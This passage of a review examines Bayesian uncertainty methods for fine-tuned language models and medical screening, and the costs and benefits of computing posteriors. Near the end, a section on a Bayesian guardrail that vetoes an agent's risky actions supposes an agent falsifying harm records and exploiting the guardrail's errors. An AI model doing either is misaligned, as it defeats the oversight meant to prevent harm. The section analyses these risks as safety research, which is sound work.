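4. Estimate a posterior over A and B, or over A alone.
5. To predict, draw several versions of this adapter, run the model with each one, and average the probabilities.

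Yang and colleagues added adapters to selected layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained only the adapters, which have about 6 million weights. The method treats the other 7 billion weights as known exactly, so it can represent uncertainty about what a few hundred fine-tuning examples imply, but not about the weights learned in pretraining.

Laplace-LoRA leaves fine-tuning unchanged and then fits a K-FAC Laplace approximation to the adapter. The tests used six sets of multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. The smallest, Winogrande-small, has 640 training questions with two possible answers each. Training for 5,000 steps with four questions per step goes through the whole set about 31 times. The fine-tuned model was nearly certain of its answers but right only 67% of the time. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 31 percentage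 points. Laplace-LoRA reduced this to 2 points without changing the accuracy. It added about 10% to the training time and 1–5% to the memory use.

BLoB, short for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation, uses variational inference during fine-tuning. It learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight in LoRA's matrix A but gives matrix B no distribution, because noise in both matrices makes early training unstable. According to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), BLoB has 1.4 times as many trainable parameters as plain LoRA. On Winogrande-small, *BLoB* (2024) reports that calibration error fell from 30 points to 9 using ten samples per prediction, with no real change in accuracy.

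In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid the extra training by adding random noise to an already trained adapter. They search for the largest amount of noise that leaves performance on some reference data almost unchanged, for example within 0.3% of the original log score. They prove that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to a generalized form of variational inference. However, the user chooses the tolerance, so the width of the posterior depends on that choice as well as on the data.

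Another approach is to replace AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, with IVON. Both adapt the step size for each weight, but IVON does so using an estimate of the loss's curvature, which also gives a Gaussian variance for each weight with almost no extra computation. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) measured 1.5 milliseconds of additional computation in a training step of 167 milliseconds. After training, they set the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variances to zero.

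They compared the methods on a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The table gives averages over six question sets.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, point estimate | 79.5% | 18.7 | −1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 8.2 | −0.55 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4% | 5.4 | −0.52 |
| IVON, ten samples | 80.7% | 10.1 | −0.65 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 80.8% | 13.3 | −0.80 |

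All the Bayesian versions improved calibration, but only IVON also improved accuracy. Its mean weights need just one pass per prediction, so users get part of the benefit without extra computation when they run the model. An earlier paper by the same group, *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (2024), reports a larger accuracy gain of 2.8% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method reduced calibration error by up to 84% in models of 7 billion to 30 billion parameters, using about 1.2 times as much compute for training as standard LoRA.

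AdamW's log score in the table is very bad. Giving every option the same probability would score −0.69 with two options and −1.39 with four. Almost any method that removes extreme confidence will therefore look good compared with this baseline.

### How much can one number do?

Yang and colleagues also compared Laplace-LoRA with temperature scaling, after setting aside a fifth of the training data to tune both. Averaged over their six question sets, the calibration error was 18.0 points for ordinary fine-tuning, 6.4 with temperature scaling and 4.8 with Laplace-LoRA. Temperature scaling thus achieved nearly 90% of Laplace-LoRA's reduction in error. But Laplace-LoRA can also set its prior from the training data alone, using the marginal likelihood, which helps when there are too few examples to hold any back.

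Good calibration is also a modest achievement on Winogrande-small, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. With Laplace-LoRA's accuracy of 67%, such a forecaster would have a log score of −0.63, compared with Laplace-LoRA's −0.60. With BLoB's accuracy of 69%, it would score −0.62, compared with BLoB's −0.63. On these questions, the posteriors removed the overconfidence but did little to separate answers that were probably right from those that were probably wrong.

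*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They argue that the usual question sets are poor tests because fine-tuning adds so little to what the models already know. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On a similar set, OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and the training-free method at every model size. Larger models were also better calibrated after ordinary fine-tuning, which leaves less miscalibration to correct.

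With an 8-billion-parameter model and Winogrande training sets of increasing size, the Bayesian methods gave better probabilities than a point estimate when data were scarce, but all the methods converged as the sets grew.

Bayesian methods also improved calibration under distribution shift. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on elementary science questions and tested it on college-level science and mathematics. The calibration error was 34 points with AdamW and about 12 with Laplace-LoRA, BLoB or IVON. Accuracy was between 40% and 42% with every method. When Samplawski and colleagues added noise to medical images, Bayesian models were less confident in their wrong answers than point estimates were, but temperature scaling again performed comparably.

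Their best result for Bayesian methods came from active learning. Each question showed the graph of a function and asked which of four equations matched it. Training started with ten labelled examples, and each round added the ten with the highest model uncertainty. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA achieved better log scores than the point estimates. The strongest was ScalaBL, a relative of BLoB that some of the same researchers had developed. Because the Bayesian methods chose examples by mutual information and the point estimates by entropy, the gain could have come from choosing better examples, from giving better probabilities after training on few examples, or from both.

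Deep ensembles did worse in these tests than they usually do on images. Combining three adapters lowered the calibration error on Winogrande-small from 31 points to 25 in Yang's experiments, but only from 30 to 29 in the BLoB experiments. The adapters share one pretrained model and overfit the same questions, so they probably share much of their overconfidence. Samplawski and colleagues found that BLoB, ScalaBL and the training-free method often outperformed ensembles and took less time to train.

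Fine-tuning took only about 5 to 20 minutes in these experiments, so most of the computation happens at prediction time. For a service with many users, running the whole language model ten times for every prediction matters far more than a slightly longer training run. Laplace-LoRA avoids the repeated runs by linearizing the model, but it then has to store how strongly each output responds to each adapter weight. This takes about 96 megabytes for 6 million weights and four answer options, but would take 768 gigabytes per predicted token for all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so the method in this form is impractical for generating text.

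### Recognizing unfamiliar text

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) sampled a larger share of a model's weights in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*. They fine-tuned the 218 million weights in the last attention layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on science textbooks. Their Bayesian version ran ten chains of small-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in parallel and kept the final sample from each.

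They then gave the models 100 scientific statements with the last word missing, both in English and translated into Samoan. The fine-tuning data contained no Samoan, so uncertainty should have been higher for the translations. The table shows how well each measure separated the two languages (0.5 is chance) and the loss on the English statements (lower is better).

| Model | AUC, total uncertainty | AUC, disagreement | Loss on English |
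|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | 0.62 | – | 4.68 |
| One fine-tuned network | 0.80 | – | 4.20 |
| Samples from one chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Samples from ten chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Sommer and Rügamer cite the improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 as evidence that sampling works for language models. Two-thirds of that gain came from averaging ten networks, and the rest from measuring only their disagreement. Duffield and colleagues didn't test ten ordinary networks, which might have done as well. They note that with a large data set their sampler adds very little noise, so a plain deep ensemble is close to their method. Samoan is also an easy case, since a simple language detector could recognize it. Unfamiliar science written in English would be a harder test.

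The ten chains predicted the English statements slightly worse than the single network did, with a loss of 4.40 instead of 4.20. This means the geometric mean of the probability they gave the correct continuation was about 18% lower. Some of the difference may be chance, because the single network's loss had a standard deviation of 0.14 over four runs. Disagreement within one chain was usually lower for Samoan than for English, so it was much worse than chance at detecting Samoan. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the chain never left one region of the posterior.

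They also used a posterior to reduce forgetting. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on a series of books, ordinary training on each new book quickly made the model worse at predicting the earlier ones. Fitting a Laplace approximation after each book and using it as the prior for the next largely prevented this. Here the posterior guides training, so predictions still need only one pass.

### Signals that need no posterior

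A user can often learn something about a model's uncertainty without a distribution over its weights. The model already computes the probability of each token when it generates an answer, though not every company lets users see these probabilities. They are most useful when each possible answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test. A long answer can have a low total probability simply because there are many ways to phrase it.

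Asking the model how confident it is takes only a few extra tokens. But the percentage it gives is itself generated text, and Shi and colleagues call its reliability controversial.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. A program generates several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. Suppose four of ten answers are "Canberra", three are "It's Canberra" and three are "Sydney". Treating each wording as different gives an entropy of 1.57 bits. Grouping by meaning gives shares of 70% and 30%, and an entropy of 0.88 bits. If all ten answers named Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero even if their wording varied.

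Semantic entropy saves little computation per question compared with a Bayesian adapter that uses ten samples, because both generate ten answers and semantic entropy also requires a model to compare their meanings. But it doesn't require retraining or access to the weights, so it works with a commercial chatbot.

Shi and colleagues object that such methods miss the model's true uncertainty because they don't include a distribution over its parameters. They are right that a network can make the same mistake every time, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. Comparing posterior samples might reveal the mistake, but only if some of them don't make it. One set of weights can still represent ignorance, though, as when a prior-fitted network forecasts 0.8 for the machine. A language model trained on a vast range of text may also learn to spread its probability when the context doesn't settle the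 answer. Semantic entropy can't distinguish that kind of ignorance from a question with many good answers, such as the one about any Australian city.

Samplawski and colleagues say that methods based on repeated answers or stated confidence are the most popular and often effective, but they left these methods out of their benchmark. The benchmark's results therefore support temperature scaling as a substitute for a Bayesian adapter in classification but don't show which signal would be best for free text.

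### Classifying, writing and acting

Sommer and Rügamer accept much of this distinction. They say that in open-ended writing, a model may be certain about the distribution of plausible next words even though the meaning varies between answers, and that the exact benefits of measuring epistemic uncertainty there are still unclear. They see a much stronger case when a language model acts as a classifier, for example to sort incoming cases or support a medical diagnosis. They also expect token-level uncertainty to be useful when a model must produce output in a fixed format for other software. They argue that an organization able to train a very large model can also afford the memory to store several copies, but this doesn't address the cost of running them all.

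The evidence from generated answers is limited but partly positive. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on school mathematics problems and took a majority vote over 32 answers. Accuracy was 66.9% with AdamW, 68.3% with IVON's mean weights, and 68.7% with eight answers from each of four posterior samples. Most of the gain therefore came from the optimizer, although the benefit of sampling the weights grew with the number of answers. With 512 answers, they report an improvement of 3.7%. IVON made little difference on a Python coding test.

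Counting votes is easy for mathematics problems because they have one correct result, but dialogue often has none. Some of the uncertainty in dialogue also comes from what the user left out rather than from the model. If a user asks an AI agent to book a table for Friday without naming the city, the agent has to ask, because neither more training data nor a better posterior would supply the missing fact.

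A long task also requires an estimate of the probability that the whole task will succeed. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of succeeding, all of them succeed only 37% of the time. Real steps are not independent, since an early misunderstanding can ruin everything that follows, and an agent can sometimes notice and repair a mistake. Even perfectly calibrated token probabilities wouldn't show how likely the agent is to finish the task correctly.

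## When does a posterior improve decisions by more than it costs?

A posterior is worth computing when it improves enough high-stakes decisions to justify the extra computation. When errors are serious, the improvement can easily justify running the model ten times per prediction, but often not a thousand times. In eye screening, approximate posteriors have improved the choice of which patients to refer to a doctor, though much less reliably when the photographs came from another country. Most of the evidence is still about predictions rather than the decisions people make with them.

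### The cost of thinking

In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*). Type I, or perfect, rationality ignores those costs.

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* explains another principle associated with Good, that a rational person never turns down free information. After learning something, a person can still choose whatever they would have chosen before, so by their own estimate the information can't make the expected result worse. This guarantee no longer holds when learning takes resources. Computing a posterior does, and those resources can be worth more than the improvement in decisions.

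Taken literally, Type II rationality creates a new problem, because deciding how much to think also takes thought. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes how each level of reasoning about resource use takes more resources. Russell and Subramanian avoid this by choosing in advance the program that performs best on a given machine over all the cases it will handle. A clinic could likewise choose a method and a number of passes once, instead of deliberating about each patient.

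### A referral rule with prices

Suppose a model classifies scans for a clinic. The prices and probabilities here are invented. A wrong answer costs 100, a human review costs 5 and always finds the right answer, and each pass through the network costs 0.001. Review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 5/100, or 5%, so the clinic refers those cases.

In 99 cases out of 100, the point estimate and the posterior lead to the same decision. In the other one, the point estimate gives a 2% chance of error and the posterior gives 12%, which is correct. Leaving that case to the model has an expected cost of 12, so referring it saves 7, or 0.07 per case overall. The net gain per case is

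f × (pL − R) − c × (K − 1)

where f is the share of cases in which the decision changes, p is the true chance of error in those cases, L is the cost of an error, R is the cost of a review, c is the cost of a pass and K is the number of passes.

| Method | Saved by better referral | Extra passes | Net gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, 10 passes | 0.070 | 0.009 | 0.061 |
| Posterior, 1,000 passes | 0.070 | 0.999 | −0.929 |
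| Ensemble of five that catches 80% of these cases | 0.056 | 0.004 | 0.052 |

The posterior is worth computing if it takes fewer than 71 passes. Papamarkou and colleagues' condition, that uncertainty estimates should take no more computing than a point estimate, is therefore stricter than Good's rule. Good's rule allows ten passes, which take ten times as much computing as one, but not the 1,000-fold increase in prediction time that Sommer and Rügamer mention.

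Changing one input at a time can reverse the answer:

| Change | Posterior, 10 passes | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.061 | 0.052 |
| The decision changes in one case in 1,000 | −0.002 | 0.002 |
| The true chance of error is 4%, not 12% | −0.019 | −0.012 |
| A pass costs 0.003 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| The ensemble catches 95% of the cases | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| A review costs 1 | −0.009 | −0.004 |

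In the last row, reviews are so cheap that the clinic refers anything above 1%. It would already refer this case using the point estimate alone, so the posterior doesn't change the decision. Raising the cost of an error to 1,000 has the same effect. A posterior is most valuable when the point estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold, and higher stakes don't guarantee that.

The clinic could also keep the point estimate and lower its threshold. Suppose nine other cases in every 100 also get a 2% chance of error, and that this estimate is correct for them. Referring every case at 2% or above catches the dangerous one but loses 3 on each of the other nine, for an overall loss of 0.20 per case. The posterior's gain comes from distinguishing the dangerous case from the other nine, so a fair test has to compare it with a point estimate used with a lower threshold.

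Training is a fixed cost. If each network costs 1,000 to train, the ensemble costs 4,000 more to train than the point estimate and recovers the difference after about 77,000 cases. A last-layer Laplace approximation adds almost nothing to the training cost. The clinic can also save passes by using the posterior only on cases that a quick check picks out. If the check picks out 5% of cases, including all the ones that matter, the clinic still gains 0.02 per case even with 1,000 passes on each selected case.

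### Referral in eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 35,126 American photographs to recognize cases that a specialist should see. They assumed that a doctor would examine the photographs with the most uncertain predictions, and measured accuracy on the rest. They repeated the test on 2,929 photographs from India, taken with different equipment and from a different population. The table shows accuracy with no photographs referred to the doctor and with half of them referred.

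| Method | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% |

We can apply the clinic's invented prices to these figures, counting missed disease and false alarms as equally bad. With half the American photographs referred, the cost per case is 4.55 for the point estimate and 3.80 for dropout. Dropout therefore saves 0.75 per case, far more than the 0.004 its four extra passes cost. In India the ensemble has the lowest cost in the table, 6.30, but sending every photograph to a doctor would cost only 5. None of the twelve methods that Band and colleagues tested would beat that at any of the referral rates they tabulate.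 At these prices, it is better not to use the model in India, even if its posterior is much better than a point estimate.

AUC, the usual measure of screening performance, was higher on the Indian photographs than on the American ones, so it would not have revealed the problem. But after referral of the most uncertain half, AUC in India fell from 92% to 80% for the point estimate and from 94% to 87% for dropout, while it rose from 91% to 94% for variational inference. A clinic that chose its method on American data would have preferred dropout, with no warning that variational inference would be better at referral in India.

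Band and colleagues also trained networks without severe cases and tested them on severe ones. Dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of the photographs, a referral rate nearly 20% lower than the point estimate needed. Other variational methods did worse than the point estimate. Every photograph in this test showed disease, so the test could not measure false alarms.

A more recent study, *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026), puts the posterior only on the last layer. That layer takes fixed features from RETFound, a large network pretrained on retinal images. On 366 photographs from the Indian collection, an ordinary last layer missed 17 cases and raised 27 false alarms. A variational last layer, selected for its sensitivity, missed 6 cases and raised 33 false alarms.

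On a larger and harder collection, the variational layer missed 129 cases and the ordinary one missed 188, but the variational layer raised 307 false alarms instead of 199. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was slightly lower (0.863 against 0.869), so most of the reduction in missed cases probably came from classifying more eyes as diseased. Lowering the ordinary layer's threshold can have the same effect. At a threshold of 3%, the ordinary layer missed no cases, but it raised 928 false alarms and classified almost every eye as diseased.

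Referral was a more promising use. When Mardhani referred the fifth of photographs with the highest entropy, a measure of total uncertainty, the variational layer missed 72 cases among the rest, down from 129 without referral. Ranking by mutual information, which measures only the epistemic part of the uncertainty, left 83 missed cases. Total uncertainty is the natural measure for this decision because it doesn't matter why a prediction is doubtful. A different uncertainty-aware layer, trained on the Indian photographs, missed only 3 cases on that collection. On the larger collection it missed 616, and referring a fifth of the photographs still left 519.

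*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports a similar pattern with corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and cancer images from a different hospital. As the shift grew, declining to answer uncertain cases became less effective at leaving the model with easy ones. Referral therefore needs testing on data from the clinic that will use it.

### Paying for labels and measurements

In active learning, the decision is which labels to buy. At the invented price, nine extra passes over 10,000 unlabelled examples cost 90. If each label costs 5, a posterior has to save 18 labels per round to cover that cost. If each label requires a laboratory experiment costing 500, saving one is more than enough. Samplawski and colleagues' results with scarce labels are encouraging, but comparing the benefit with the computing cost would require converting their better log scores into labels saved.

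Hinds, Koermer and Geyer (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied a problem in which data are very expensive. The Mars rover Curiosity fires a laser at rocks and records the light from the resulting plasma, from which a network estimates the amounts of nine oxides. The researchers had only 375 laboratory samples of known composition for training and 48 for testing. They compared 95% intervals from three methods, using a score that penalizes wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value, so lower scores are better.

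| Method | Average error | Intervals containing the truth | The same, potassium oxide only | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 11 | 1.82 | 99% | 98% | 5.56 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.92 | 96% | 87% | 6.18 |
| Variational inference | 2.17 | 95% | 80% | 6.70 |

The ensemble did best overall, although its intervals were wider than necessary. Its epistemic uncertainty tended to be higher where its errors were larger. On 253 spectra from Mars, that uncertainty generally rose more than the variational method's. Nobody knows the true composition of those rocks, so the accuracy of their intervals is unknown too.

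The study is a weak test of Bayesian inference because the Laplace approximation was numerically unstable and the variational method used only a ten-thousandth of the usual KL penalty. Hinds and colleagues report no separate result for an ordinary network, but the Laplace approximation probably behaved much like one, since it had almost no epistemic uncertainty. If so, the ensemble improved the interval score by about 10% over an ordinary network. They trained 30 networks for the ensemble and kept 11, discarding 19 that predicted a constant value.

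Hinds and colleagues suggest that mission scientists could use this uncertainty to choose which rock to examine next. A rover's time is so valuable that training 30 small networks would be easily justified if it improved the choice, but the experiments evaluate only the predictions.

### Decisions that depend on several outcomes

Some decisions need the probability that several things happen together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two people who each expect the next toss of a coin to land tails with probability 1/3. One is sure that every toss has an independent 1/3 chance of landing tails. The other thinks the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. The first person gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it 1/3. No score based on single tosses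 can distinguish the forecasts they make before the first toss.

Their second example is a service that recommends two films, with the goal that the customer enjoys at least one. There are two types of customer, and this customer's type is unknown. The table gives the chance that each type would enjoy each film.

| Customer | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 100% | 0% | 73% | 50% |
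| Second type | 0% | 100% | 50% | 73% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 62% | 62% |

Films C and D look best when judged one at a time, but there is a 13% chance that the customer dislikes both. Recommending A and B is almost certain to succeed. A posterior over customer types shows this because each sample predicts the customer's reactions to all four films together. Averaging each film's probability separately loses the dependence between those reactions. Dependence between outcomes also explains why, after the machine succeeds in three out of three trials, three more successes are more probable under the posterior than under a fixed success rate of 0.8.

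Wen and colleagues also prove a general bound. If rewards range from 0 to 1, acting on an approximate joint prediction instead of the exact Bayesian one lowers the expected reward by at most

√(2 × KL divergence)

where the divergence is the expected one between the two joint predictions. A divergence of 0.005 limits the loss to 0.1. The bound measures the loss from approximation, so it doesn't protect against a bad prior or likelihood.

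Joint predictions matter most when an agent learns from its own actions. Thompson sampling, for example, draws one possible world from the posterior, takes the action that would be best in that world, and updates the posterior with the result. Wen and colleagues show that a version of this method is nearly optimal in simple repeated choices if its joint predictions are accurate. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) compared popular deep learning methods on artificial data and found clear differences between their joint predictions of ten outcomes. Standard tests of single predictions may therefore miss one of the best reasons to use a posterior. But an ensemble also makes joint predictions, since each member can predict all the outcomes.

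### A bound on an agent's chance of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a posterior over theories of how the world works to veto an AI system's dangerous actions. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimated risk is too high.

Averaging over the theories can understate the risk if the correct one has a low posterior probability. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and predict a risk of harm of 1%, 30% and 90% respectively. The average risk is 5.1%, but if the second theory is correct, the true risk is 30%. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a plausible theory that predicts a high risk. One version of their method chooses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and risk, which here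 is the second, and uses its estimate of 30%. They prove that, with enough independent data from a fixed source, the method's estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its data are rarely independent. For this case the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps theory i if

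P(i | D) ≥ α × (the total probability of theory i and every theory ranked above it)

It then uses the highest risk among the theories it has kept. In the example, α = 0.05 keeps the first two theories and gives 30%, while α = 0.01 keeps all three and gives 90%. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the result is an upper bound on the true risk at every step.

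A small α also helps against tampering. A theory about whether harm occurred and a theory about whether someone recorded it fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. A cautious guardrail keeps both theories, so it can treat the first attempt to falsify the records as harmful.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. A reward above a set level caused an explosion and ended the episode. The agent started with 1,024 equally probable theories, so a 90% guarantee would require α below about 0.0001. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the simple posterior average, which has no such guarantee.

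The main practical objection is the amount of computation. The guardrail needs a posterior over a set of theories broad enough to include the true one, and it has to search that set for a cautious theory before each action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding the set of theories to keep is much harder than approximating the posterior. They suggest training a neural network to do this quickly, but the proofs assume an exact posterior, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. Including more theories also usually means a smaller prior probability for the true one, which requires a smaller α and makes the guardrail more cautious. Good's rule could justify spending a great deal on computation to prevent a catastrophe, but not on a guardrail that blocks nearly everything or has errors an agent can exploit.

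### Who uses these methods?

As of early 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no publicized industrial use of Bayesian neural networks. Band and colleagues later listed successful applications in medical diagnosis, computer vision, scientific discovery and autonomous driving, but success in research doesn't mean a company or hospital relies on the method.

In November 2024, 38 researchers discussed the question at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They included Papamarkou and Wilson, who advocate Bayesian deep learning, and Wenzel, who led the 2020 critique. The seminar's report, *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI* (Fortuin, Khan and colleagues), concludes that Bayesian methods often "underdeliver in terms of real-world impact". MBZUAI's announcement of a follow-up workshop of the same title, held in October 2025, repeats that judgement, but it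 isn't an independent assessment because Fortuin and Papamarkou helped to organize the workshop. Neither document includes a count of deployments, and companies needn't disclose which methods their products use.

*Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (2025) describes epistemic uncertainty estimation in medicine as largely underexplored, with no consensus on the best method. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, a study of radiotherapy software, notes that even deep ensembles are often too slow to be feasible when clinicians are short of time. The clearest example of a product in this area may be Prior Labs' TabPFN, though it has no posterior over its own weights.

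The Dagstuhl participants agreed that uncertainty estimates are valuable, but accepted that non-Bayesian methods can sometimes provide them. They wanted benchmarks in which a program makes a series of decisions or chooses its own data, and is scored on the value of its decisions. Fortuin and colleagues report that the participants saw the ability to update a model without completely retraining it as the critical benefit unique to Bayesian methods.

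That benefit could save compute. Suppose retraining a model takes 1,000 units of compute, fitting a posterior takes 200 and each later update takes 50. If the updated model predicts as well as a retrained one, the posterior saves 750 units by the first update and another 950 with each later one. Duffield and colleagues' experiment gives some support for that condition, since a Laplace approximation largely stopped Llama 2 from forgetting earlier books as it learned new ones.
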